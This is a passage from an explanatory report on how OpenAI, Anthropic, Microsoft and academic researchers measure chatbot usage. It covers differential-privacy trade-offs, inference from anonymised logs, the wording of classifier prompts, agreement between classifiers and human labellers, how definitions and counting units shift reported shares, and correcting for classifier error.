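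Differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Each row in the table gives the epsilons for clustering and keyword counts.

| Epsilon (clustering, keywords) | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 90.7% |
| 10, 5 | 72.3% |
| 8, 4 | 46.1% |
| 4, 2 | 27.1% |
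| 2, 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest and strongest privacy settings. Lowering the clustering epsilon from 10 to 8 cut the number of clusters by 11% but the share of topics found by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which kinds from their evaluation.

A language model compared the two sets of summaries and rated Urania's better in 62 to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately.

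Cluster sizes and the keyword list each use an additional epsilon of 1, so the total in the last row is about 5. OpenAI guarantees an epsilon of 2 with almost no loss of accuracy in its main figures. Its task is easier because it only counts messages in existing categories. Urania also has to discover the categories, and a noisy algorithm can miss a topic. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, and Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

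Google has since applied Urania to its own traffic with a much lower epsilon. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%, plus any delta.

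The noise needed to hide one conversation does not grow with the number of conversations, so it matters less in a large sample. The results are also coarser. Tucker-Ray and colleagues reported roughly 800 clusters, with an average of up to about 2,600 conversations each, compared with about 150 in the simplified copy of Clio. They left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and conversations whose purpose was unclear, so their results describe the common and easily recognised uses of image tools better than the unusual ones.

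### What people can infer from anonymised text

Removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, but a language model could still often infer the user's country and gender. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group on a measure where 1 is perfect.

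Many of the inferences relied on stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. People who match the stereotypes therefore lose some privacy, and others may end up with a false profile.

Personal information was also common in the original messages. Zaman and Garimella found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, whereas Clio's auditor rated only about 10% of raw conversations as private. Zaman and Garimella defined it more broadly, counting many kinds of personal information, while the auditor looked for text that could identify someone. A message about a divorce, for example, may be highly personal without identifying anyone.

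These findings apply most directly to datasets that contain whole histories. OpenAI separates the messages in its sample from the accounts, which gives an analyst much less information, and published totals contain even less.

Summaries may still reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report that attacks on a local copy of Clio revealed the medical history in up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in tests. Anthropic considers such an attack on its real system possible but extremely difficult. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial College audit did not adequately rule it out and that only a formal guarantee would.

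Releasing the full text is riskier than publishing percentages. Northeastern University reported that a researcher had identified a scientist from interviews that Anthropic published without names. Anthropic replied that participants knew their answers would become public. These were interviews, not chat logs, so the case has little bearing on published percentages, but it does show why companies are reluctant to release conversations for others to check.

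### What privacy costs in measurement

Companies usually protect small groups by withholding figures about them, which is called small-cell suppression. OpenAI reports on regions such as US states only where its privacy thresholds allow, and it combines rare work activities under "Other". Its rule against publishing cells with 100 or fewer weighted messages also excludes unreliable counts, since noise with a standard deviation of 13.7 could turn a count of 100 into 75 or 125.

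Suppression is misleading when missing figures appear as zeros. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe an Anthropic measure of how much people use Claude for each task in O*NET. Tasks with fewer than 100 observations (about 0.0025% of traffic) score zero. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched to this measure scored above zero.

A zero in Anthropic's data can mean that nobody used Claude for a task, that fewer than 100 observations involved it (a the threshold set for privacy), or that an earlier study had rated it as unsuitable for AI. Anthropic gives tasks rated unsuitable a zero no matter how often people use Claude for them. An economist who reads every zero as "no use" will therefore underestimate how widely AI has spread.

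Many small omissions can add up. The threshold implies about 4 million observations in total. As a hypothetical example, if 5,000 tasks had 50 observations each, the measure would show no use for any of them, although together they would make up about 6% of the traffic.

Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the table omits that figure. Anthropic treats this inference as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. To prevent it, the company would have to withhold a second figure and lose more of the data.

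Privacy rules can also remove topics that are not private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss some important clusters about public figures or organisations because its instructions remove proper nouns. For example, Clio could find many conversations about elections without showing which candidate they concerned.

The drawback that is hardest to measure is mislabelling that nobody can check against the original text. Anthropic (2026) found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. In its pilot with outside researchers, it removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Researchers could normally settle such a doubt by reading a few hundred of the conversations.

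The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading categories for Claude's users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the most active users of Bing Copilot, and that many of its later conversations are repeated templates that look like requests from software. OpenAI also validates its classifiers on WildChat, so they may be less accurate on the private messages used to estimate the 32.2% work share.

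## How a language model sorts conversations into categories

The 32.2% work share depends on how a language model answers one short question about each of a million messages. OpenAI has published the wording of this question and three others, so readers can see how the model should treat borderline cases.

### OpenAI's instructions

Chatterji and colleagues used five classifiers in the 2025 study. Four of them (work, intent, topic and O*NET activity) also supply the figures in Signals. The fifth, interaction quality, rated whether an exchange seemed to go well for the user.

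To identify work-related messages, OpenAI instructs the model to answer 1 if the user's last message seems likely to be related to "doing some work/employment" and 0 if not. The instruction includes one example of each, a request to rewrite an HR complaint (1) and a question about whether ice reduces pimples (0). It doesn't define work any further. It also has no "can't tell" option, so the model has to guess when a message contains no clue, and those guesses count as much as its answers in clear cases.

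The intent instruction has three categories. "Asking" covers requests for information or advice, such as a question about last year's inflation rate. "Doing" covers requests to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code. "Expressing" covers messages that do neither. In the 2025 study, the shares were 51.6%, 34.6% and 13.8%, respectively, according to the trade site Search Engine Journal.

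OpenAI's Signals page describes Expressing more narrowly than the instruction does, as messages in which users share views or feelings. A message that says only "ok, thanks" counts as Expressing under the instruction but hardly fits the page's description. Readers who rely on the page could therefore overestimate how often people confide in ChatGPT.

For topics, the model chooses one of 24 detailed labels, which a program then combines into seven:

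| Published topic | Detailed labels |
|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Seeking Information | Specific facts; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
| Writing | Editing the user's text; personal messages; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction |
| Technical Help | Mathematics; data analysis; programming |
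| Multimedia | Creating images; analysing images; other media |
| Self-Expression | Greetings and small talk; relationships and reflection; games and role play |
| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

Very similar questions can fall under different topics. In OpenAI's examples, "How do black holes work?" counts as Practical Guidance because it is tutoring, while "What is regenerative agriculture?" counts as Seeking Information because it is a request for a specific fact. Advice on cleaning hardwood floors is Practical Guidance, but advice on cooking salmon is Seeking Information. The topic files contain only the seven broad topics, so a reader who would rather count recipes as Practical Guidance can't recalculate the shares.

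The O*NET instruction lists 332 "intermediate work activities", such as "Edit written materials or documents". The model must choose one of these or an extra code for unclear messages, and explain its choice in one sentence. It should choose an activity only if there is direct evidence that the user is trying to do it, but the user doesn't have to be at work. In one of OpenAI's examples, the message "french revolution causes" counts as researching historical or social issues, although it could easily be homework. OpenAI therefore publishes one table of activities for all messages and another for work messages only.

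The work and intent instructions also tell the model not to carry out any requests in the conversation. Otherwise, a model asked to classify a request for a poem might write the poem instead.

### Why the model reads earlier messages

Many messages make no sense alone. "Make it shorter" could refer to a court filing or a birthday card. Whole conversations give more context, but some people keep one conversation going for months and move between unrelated topics, so no single label would fit the whole conversation. OpenAI's researchers compromised by labelling one message at a time and letting the model read up to ten earlier ones.

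The limit on earlier messages can leave out important information, such as a user's mention fifteen messages ago that the text was for a client. The earlier messages that are included can also cause errors when someone changes the subject. After nine messages about a job application, the model might classify a question about dinner as part of the job search, even though the instruction asks only about the last message.

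The O*NET instruction covers the user's messages as a series, with no rule to focus on the latest one. The activity label may therefore describe an earlier request while the topic label describes the latest. A table that combines the two could then pair labels from different requests.

In *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, outside researchers Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied OpenAI's topic instruction to ChatGPT histories that users had donated. To save money, they gave each conversation one topic based on its first five exchanges. Their topic shares therefore miss anything that came up only later, and a conversation with a hundred messages counts the same as one with two.

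### One message, four labels

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph about dehydration in older people and writes, "Can you check that this is right and make it shorter?" The table shows the labels OpenAI's instructions seem to call for. A real model could assign different ones.

| Classifier | Likely label | Why another label is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Depends on earlier messages | A leaflet for a care home is work, but a note for the user's mother is not |
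| Intent | Doing | Checking a fact is Asking, but shortening a text is Doing |
| Topic | Editing the user's text (Writing) | The medical check could make it a health question (Practical Guidance) |
| O*NET activity | Edit written materials or documents | "Research healthcare issues" and examining documents for accuracy also fit |

The user made two requests, but each classifier can record only one. The intent instruction favours Doing whenever a message includes a request for output. The topic instruction is to choose whatever is most relevant to the last message, which doesn't help much when that message contains both requests. If the model consistently chooses editing in such cases, the published shares will understate how often people use ChatGPT to check medical information.

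The work label is the least certain. If nothing in the last eleven messages shows who the paragraph is for, the model may go by the paragraph's tone. A formal paragraph could look like work even if a daughter wrote it for her mother's carers.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's categories

Anthropic also asks about purpose, but its classifier chooses between work, coursework and personal. If the user in the example were a nursing student writing an assignment, Anthropic's classifier should choose coursework, while OpenAI's should answer that the message isn't work. In the donated histories, 19.6% of conversations were coursework and 20.8% were work, so the coursework category separates a large group that OpenAI's question combines with personal use.

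Anthropic classifies work activities at a more detailed level of O*NET than OpenAI does. The database describes about 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026, *Where can AI be used?*). Each task belongs to a particular occupation, whereas OpenAI's 332 activities are shared across occupations. For example, a nurse, a lawyer and a journalist may all edit documents, but O*NET describes their tasks separately. Anthropic can therefore assign conversations to occupations.

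The extra detail requires more guesswork. A request to shorten the paragraph about dehydration could match a task for editors or one for health educators, and the choice determines which occupation the conversation is counted under. Many O*NET tasks also combine several activities, and Cai and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell which part applies. If someone asks a chatbot to draft a report, and the closest task involves writing reports and presenting them to clients, the match makes it look as if AI also helped with the presentation. Cai and colleagues tried to solve this by splitting O*NET's tasks into 15,989 simpler activities, such as "Select method".

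A model also can't carefully compare 20,000 tasks in one step. For its first Economic Index, Anthropic arranged the tasks in a three-level tree. The model chose a broad group, then a narrower group within it, and finally a task. This makes each choice easier, but an early mistake rules out the correct task. If the model chose correctly 95% of the time at each level, it would reach the right task only about 86% of the time.

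Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft classified each Copilot conversation twice using the same 332 activities as OpenAI, recording which activities matched the user's goal and which matched what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a dishwasher, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI gives advice. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no activity in common.

In research on jobs, the user's goal shows which work people get help with, while the AI's action shows which work the AI does itself. A large share of conversations about repairs might mean that the AI helps repairers with their work, or that fewer people need to phone a support line. OpenAI's instruction covers only the user's goal, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

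All of these lists are fixed in advance, so a common use can go unnoticed if nobody thought to include it. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped the donated conversations without a list, they found clusters of religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI has no label for religion, so a question about scripture might count as tutoring, a specific fact or personal reflection, which belong to three different published topics.

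### How often classifiers and people agree

Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, a sample the blog *Thoughtful Technologist* criticises as tiny for a study of millions of messages. Agreement between the classifier and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was reportedly a high 0.83 on what counted as work. The human labellers' agreement with each other was only 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on interaction quality.

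A kappa of 0.46 means that people often disagree about the topic. If two labellers would agree on 20% of conversations by chance, this kappa means they chose the same label for about 57%. No classifier can match both people when they disagree, so part of each topic's published share depends on how the model labels conversations that careful readers would label differently from one another.

Agreement on interaction quality is close to chance. Search Engine Journal reported from the same study that Asking messages had 4.45 good interactions for every bad one, compared with 2.76 for Doing messages, and took this as a sign that users were more satisfied with answers to questions. That conclusion has little support if people who read the same exchange can barely agree on whether it went well.

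A sample of 149 conversations is large enough to show that the work classifier is useful, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. If it agreed with people on 90% of the conversations, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The sample is much too small to test the 24 detailed topic labels, which average about six conversations each. A test this small could easily miss errors in a rare category such as data analysis.

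Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran a similar test on the donated histories, which come from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. With Anthropic's purpose instruction, the model agreed with the human label on 88% of conversations (a kappa of 0.82). Most of its errors were personal conversations that it labelled as work, often because the user wrote in a professional style. There were 15 of these, and they make the reported share of work too high unless the researchers correct for them.

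Intent was harder to classify, with a kappa of 0.55. The model found 78% of the conversations that the human reader labeled Expressing, but the human reader agreed with only 35% of the model's Expressing labels. People often describe their situation before asking for something, and the model tended to mistake the description for the purpose. For example, someone who writes at length about their symptoms and then asks what a medicine does is mainly asking a question.

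The test shows how easily a model can mistake a personal question for self-expression, but it can't show exactly how accurate OpenAI's Expressing figure is, because the two studies defined the category differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and they added an "Other" category for whatever was left. OpenAI's definition excludes any message that contains a request, which should prevent many of these errors if the model follows it.

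Accuracy may also vary between countries. The kappa for intent ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil. Each country had 50 conversations or fewer, so much of this gap could be chance. If the gap is real, differences between countries in the published figures could partly reflect how accurately the model classifies each country's conversations.

Anthropic has published similar material for some of its research. For example, the appendix to its study of emotional conversations contains the definitions and instructions and describes a manual validation.

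### What public chats show about private ones

WildChat can be a useful test even if its mix of topics differs from ChatGPT's. If the classifier recognised work messages equally well in both, its sensitivity and specificity would also apply to the private data, even if work were much more common in one of them. But the messages within a category can differ too. Work messages in WildChat might mostly be programming questions, which are easy to recognise, while those in private chats might more often be vague requests to improve a paragraph.

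A related paper on Garimella's website found that WildChat contains four to seven times as much programming as a broader sample. WildChat's users also knew their conversations would be shared, so they may have avoided the sensitive personal messages that are hardest to classify.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, all of which predate the first month of Signals. About 67% of their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short can't show whether ten earlier messages help the classifier or confuse it. Because of its age, the sample is also a poor guide to newer uses. Requests for images and other media grew from 2.0% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026, according to Rijo.

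Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, compared WildChat with private traffic directly, but for a different purpose. They had recent models write new answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and measured how often the models misbehaved, for example by inventing facts. They compared these rates with those in real ChatGPT use. For three recent models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average.

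Accuracy to within a factor of three is good for rare failures, because the rates in the study ranged from common to about one in 100,000. It would be useless for a figure such as the work share, because an estimate of 32% could then mean a true value anywhere from 11% to 96%. The study also tested how models respond, whereas a classifier's accuracy depends on how well it identifies what users want. The study supports using WildChat as a rough check but doesn't show that a kappa of 0.83 would hold for private messages.

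### Why the figures change between releases

The 2025 study and Signals 3.0 use the same instructions, according to OpenAI's README, but their results differ:

| Measure | 2025 study | Signals 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Work, early | 47% (June 2024) | 51.6% (July 2024) |
| Work, latest | 27% (June 2025) | 32.2% (September 2026) |
| Writing, early | 36% (July 2024) | 34.1% (July 2024) |
| Writing, latest | 24% (mid-2025) | 21.4% (September 2026) |
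| Seeking Information, latest | 24% (mid-2025) | about 20% (September 2026) |

The gap between the two series in mid-2024 suggests that the Signals work figures are higher throughout. If the series are joined, work use appears to have recovered from 27% to 32.2% since June 2025, but that recovery may not be real.

Information seeking has grown within the Signals series, but the same mistake would make it appear to fall from 24% to about 20%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that it is now about as common as writing, although the increase is smaller than in the earlier data. A website owner worried about losing visitors to ChatGPT could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the figures come from one release or two.

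Some of the differences come from OpenAI's new sampling method, which gives long conversations more weight. If work conversations contained about 20% more messages than others, this alone would raise a work share of 47% to about 51.6%. The change could also explain the lower figure for information seeking, since people may need only one or two messages to look something up. OpenAI could check this by publishing the average length of conversations in each category.

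The classifier may have changed as well. *openai-classifier-prompts* (cipherself, 2025), a collection of the study's instructions, identifies the model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. OpenAI's README for the first Signals release describes the classifiers only as based on language models. The same instructions can produce different labels with a different model, especially for a question as open as whether a message is "likely part of work". Rijo also counts 23 detailed topics in version 3.0, one fewer than in version 1.0, though the difference may only reflect how they were counted. To measure any effect of a new model on the figures, OpenAI would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same messages.

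## How definitions and units of counting change the figures

A classifier that never made a mistake would still produce different figures for different questions. The share of ChatGPT use that is "about health" could mean conversations mainly about health, conversations that involve health at all, or people who ever bring it up. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that a US research panel shared between July 2025 and June 2026, gives a figure for each:

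| What Rutgers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversations whose main subject is health and medicine | 10.2% |
| Conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |
| People with at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject | 49% |

These figures are consistent with each other, but a headline with only one of them could make health look like either a minor use or a very common one.

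### What counts as a health conversation

The 10.2% comes from a language model that read the user's side of each conversation and chose one main subject from a list of 28. If someone spent most of a conversation planning a holiday and then asked which vaccines they needed, the main subject would probably be travel. The 22% comes from a classifier that checked every conversation for health content. This broader count includes emotional support, which makes up 20% of the health conversations.

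Emotional support explains only part of the gap. It accounts for about 4.4% of all conversations (20% of 22%), so excluding it would still leave 17.6% about health. At least 7.4% of all conversations were therefore about some other aspect of health but had a different main subject.

OpenAI defines the category differently, combining health with fitness, beauty and self-care under one topic label, so a question about shaping eyebrows counts. In its examples, OpenAI also counts a request for tips on reducing stress, but it puts "I'm feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, and a question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research under requests for specific facts. A separate OpenAI report put health care at more than 5% of all messages, according to Medical Economics (2026). That report also discussed insurance and medical bills.

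The definition matters just as much for politics. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Of these, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% were about society at large. For a study of how chatbots affect public debate, the relevant share is therefore about 3.4% of conversations.

### Messages, conversations and users

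The unit of counting can change a figure even when everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose five people use a chatbot for a month (the numbers are invented):

| User | Conversations | Health conversations | Messages | Health messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Beth | 4 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Emma | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 100 | 6 |

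Health makes up 6% of messages and 15% of conversations, but 60% of users asked about it.

Much of the gap comes from Amir, who sends 70% of the messages and never asks about health. Without him, health's share would be 20% of messages, 30% of conversations and 75% of users. Real users also differ widely in how much they write. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, so an established user affects message shares more than a newcomer does.

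The length of conversations matters too. If every message in a health conversation is about health, then:

share of messages = share of conversations × (average length of health conversations / average length of all conversations)

In the example, health conversations have two messages and the average conversation has five, so health's share of messages is 15% × 2/5 = 6%. If Dev's health conversation had 42 messages instead of 2, because he was trying to understand a diagnosis, health would make up 46 of 140 messages, or about 33%. Its shares of conversations and users would not change.

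Health accounts for 10.2% of conversations in Rutgers' data and 5% of messages in OpenAI's, and much of the difference could arise because health conversations are shorter than others. The market research company MFour reports an average of 13.2 messages per conversation in its own US panel. If health conversations averaged half that length, 10.2% of conversations would be 5.1% of messages. Half is only a guess, and OpenAI's figure is also global and uses a different definition.

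Medical Economics confuses messages with conversations when it equates OpenAI's figure of 5% of messages being about health with billions of conversations a week. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, 5% would be about 875 million messages a week, and fewer conversations. Traffic would have had to more than double to reach even two billion health messages a week.

The share of users who discuss a topic also depends on the period measured. If someone has one conversation a week, and each has a 2% chance of concerning health, they have a 2% chance of being counted as a health user in a given week but about a 65% chance over a year. OpenAI's estimate that about one in four regular users sends a health-related prompt each week therefore isn't comparable with Rutgers' 49%, which covers twelve months.

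The 49% also shows how unevenly use is spread. Rutgers' figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about 52 each. If everyone had 52 conversations and each had a 10.2% chance of being mainly about health, more than 99% of people would have had at least one such conversation. Either many people in the panel had only a few conversations or health conversations are concentrated among certain people, and probably both are true.

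OpenAI labels individual messages, so small talk in a work conversation can also be counted as non-work. The blog *Thoughtful Technologist* tried the work instruction from Chatterji and colleagues on an invented work conversation that ended with a casual remark, and the classifier labelled it as not work. The blogger considers this misleading because the whole conversation gets the wrong label, but OpenAI's label applies only to the one message. If someone sends nine messages about a contract and then "thanks", it would be valid to report a work share of either 100%, by giving the conversation a single label, or perhaps 90%, by labelling each message separately.

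### One label or several

OpenAI's work share is 32.2%, while work in Rutgers' list ranks below health and peaks at about one conversation in nine, in mid-morning. The gap is partly due to how each defines work. Rutgers treats work as one of 28 subjects, so a nurse's question about a medicine can count as either health or work, but not both. OpenAI classifies work separately from topic, so it can count the same question under each.

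When each conversation gets one label, the shares add up to 100%, which makes them easy to compare and chart. But when one share rises, others have to fall. Health peaks at about one conversation in eight around 5 and 6 a.m., which could happen because people ask less about everything else at that hour, even if no more of them ask about health.

If each conversation can have several labels, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and a rise in one subject's share doesn't necessarily lower the others. Researchers also have to decide how much of a conversation must be about a subject before it counts. A passing mention of a headache could count as health under one rule but not another.

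Most lists also have a category for whatever doesn't fit, but what it covers varies. In OpenAI's topic tables it includes messages whose purpose is unclear, while in the tables of work activities it contains activities the classifier identified but that were too rare to publish separately.

OpenAI tells the model that "other" should be "pretty rare", which may lead it to choose a poorly fitting label, so a small "other" share doesn't prove that the list of categories fits what people do. Leaving out unclear messages also raises the remaining shares. If 9 of 100 messages are about health and 10 are unclear, health is 9% of all messages but 10% of those with a known topic.

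Grouping can hide a use even when it has its own label. The Signals topic files, for example, report programming only as part of Technical Help. In the 2025 study, programming was 4.2% of messages and Technical Help about 5.1%. If programming fell and mathematics rose by the same amount, the Technical Help total would stay the same. Health is likewise reported only as part of Practical Guidance.

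The names of groups can also mislead. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls multimedia the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages, and links the growth to a new image model released in April. But in the examples in OpenAI's topic instruction, slides for a tax law conference and a spreadsheet of mortgage payments also count as multimedia. Some of the growth could therefore come from office documents, and the group total can't show how much.

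Measures of variety also depend on how finely a list divides activities. OpenAI reported that users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up, based on a list of 53 categories. If someone asks for recipes and later for shopping advice, a detailed list counts two tasks, but the list of seven topics counts only one because both fall under Seeking Information. OpenAI's count is also cumulative, so it can't fall, even if someone tries a task once and never does it again.

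### Work, study and unpaid work

Chatterji and colleagues say their work label shows whether a message is for paid work, but the instruction given to the model refers only to "work/employment", which could also cover unpaid work. A volunteer doing a charity's accounts and someone organising care for a parent are both working, but not as employees. The instruction doesn't specify whether their messages count, so it is unclear whether the 32.2% includes unpaid work.

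Job search is another unclear case because it relates to employment, but the person isn't yet doing the job. OpenAI's topic instruction lists help with a cover letter under personal writing, but the work instruction has no example of a job application. If the model counts applications as work, a rise in unemployment could increase the reported work share even as people did less paid work.

Counting study as work makes a bigger difference. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed, coursework was almost as common as work, so including it would nearly double the work share.

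Anthropic has a separate category for study, which it called education in the report that introduced the measure and coursework in March 2026. Learning Spanish for a holiday is education but not coursework. If the classifier's instructions changed along with the name, the new definition could explain part of any change in the category's share.

The best definition depends on what the figure is for. An economist who wants to compare chatbot use with wages or company output needs to count only paid work. To estimate how much time chatbots save people, they would also need to count unpaid work, such as filling in a family's tax return.

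### Tutoring and finished schoolwork

According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about one in ten messages in the 2025 study involved tutoring. That isn't the share of messages about schoolwork. OpenAI's examples show how requests that a student might make in one evening fall under different labels:

| Request | Detailed label | Published topic |
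|---|---|---|
| Explain derivatives and integrals | Tutoring or teaching | Practical Guidance |
| Find the integral of sin(x) | Mathematical calculation | Technical Help |
| Explain inheritance in Java | Computer programming | Technical Help |
| Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln | Arguments and summaries | Writing |
| Improve the flow and grammar of an essay | Editing the user's text | Writing |

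Only one of the five counts as tutoring. The tutoring share therefore leaves out much of the help that students get from ChatGPT, including writing essays and doing calculations for them. It also includes people who aren't studying, such as an adult who asks how black holes work.

None of these labels can show whether a student is learning or cheating. A student who asks for the integral of sin(x) may be copying the answer or checking their own, and one who asks for an explanation may paste it into an assignment. Researchers would need to know what the student did before and after the conversation to tell learning from cheating.

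The school calendar gives some indication of how much use comes from students. Researchers at Rutgers University found that the share of questions about schoolwork rises in late August, dips at Thanksgiving and falls by half over the winter break. This suggests that the category does capture students' work. The remaining half may include assignments due in January, but may also come from people learning for other reasons.

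### Asking and Doing, automation and augmentation

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to measure whether people hand tasks over to a chatbot or use it for help. OpenAI separates Asking (seeking information or advice) from Doing (requesting an output such as an email). Anthropic instead separates automation (delegating to Claude) from augmentation (collaborating with it).

Anthropic groups five types of conversation into two categories, automation and augmentation. Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and feedback loops, in which the user mainly reports results such as error messages. Augmentation covers working on a task together over several steps, learning about a subject, and having Claude check the user's own work.

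Doing and automation are therefore not the same thing, as these invented examples show:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | Doing | Automation |
| Explain how a tax rule works | Asking | Augmentation |
| Draft a speech, then revise it together | Doing | Augmentation |
| Fix a program, with the user pasting in each new error | Doing | Automation |

Someone revising a speech with a chatbot asks for output in almost every message, so OpenAI's classifier should label those messages Doing. Anthropic counts the same conversation as augmentation because the user and the chatbot go back and forth. Doing and augmentation could therefore increase together.

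The published trends differ in direction. In the 2025 study, messages were split about evenly between Asking and Doing in mid-2024, but a year later Doing had fallen to about a third. United Nations University reports 49% Asking and 40% Doing for the same study, probably averaged over the whole period. On Claude.ai, meanwhile, directive conversations became more common, and automation overtook augmentation.

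David Deming, an economist who co-wrote the 2025 study, gives two reasons for the difference. The instructions differ and, more importantly, Anthropic classified only conversations it could match to job tasks, while OpenAI classified everything. Doing is more common at work, so the rapid growth of personal use lowered the share of doing at OpenAI but had much less effect on Anthropic's figures.

The effect can be large. United Nations University reports that 56% of work messages in the 2025 study were Doing. Suppose that 25% of other messages were Doing too (an invented figure), and that neither percentage ever changed. If the work share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, as it has in Signals, the overall share of Doing would still fall by six points:

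0.516 × 56% + 0.484 × 25% ≈ 41%

0.322 × 56% + 0.678 × 25% ≈ 35%

Deming's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why directive conversations became more common among the job-related ones. Claude's users and features also changed, and Anthropic counts conversations rather than messages. Readers can partly test the explanation, since OpenAI publishes monthly shares of Asking and Doing separately for work and other messages. If Deming is right, the share of Doing should have fallen less among work messages than among all messages.

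In November 2025, augmentation on Claude.ai rose five points to 52% and automation fell four points to 45%. Anthropic suggests new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Augmentation then reached 53% in February 2026. Automation fell sharply in the API data over the same period, but PPC Land attributes this to a shift in how workflows are classified. The fall may therefore not mean companies delegated less.

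OpenAI has also changed its message, and in August 2026 it described ChatGPT as moving "from asking to doing". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. This compares work use with non-work use, so it doesn't show a change over time. Asking is still the largest category outside work.

In the report that launched Signals, OpenAI suggested that if usage looks more like augmentation than replacement, policymakers should focus on productivity, mobility and the quality of work. Neither company's categories can show whether AI is replacing workers. If someone asks ChatGPT about a contract instead of paying a lawyer, the message is classified as Asking, even though the lawyer has lost a client. An employee who delegates a weekly report to Claude may spend the saved time on other work and keep the same job.

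### Broad and narrow definitions

A narrow definition makes a figure easier to interpret. If health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, readers know that people came to those conversations mostly to discuss health. Narrow definitions also keep passing mentions from inflating the figure. They suit questions about what a product is mainly for, or which uses take up most of its traffic.

A broad definition is better for finding out how often a chatbot might affect someone's health. A person planning a marathon may mention chest pain in one message, and a bad answer could be dangerous even though the conversation is mainly about running. A regulator who classified conversations only by their main subject would miss this one. To find out how many people might receive medical advice, the regulator would need to use a broad definition and count users.

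The choice of definition matters especially for mental health. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for doctors of an article in JAMA Network Open, notes that some analyses make mental health conversations look extremely rare, while others describe emotional reliance on chatbots as almost routine. Most of this use resembles everyday emotional conversation rather than an explicit request for help. A definition limited to explicit requests would miss most of it, but one that covered all emotional conversation would put complaints about a bad day in the same category as crises.

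## How classifier errors distort a reported share and how to correct it

In the 2025 study, OpenAI's classifier labelled 27% of ChatGPT messages from June 2025 as work. That share includes some messages that were not about work and leaves out some that were. If researchers know how often a classifier makes each mistake, they can use the reported share to estimate the true one.

### From a reported share to a prevalence

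The reported share has two parts, the work messages that the classifier recognised and the other messages that it mislabelled:

reported share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

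The same formula works for text. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, an engineering post from the job site Indeed, derives it for records that a language model has labelled.

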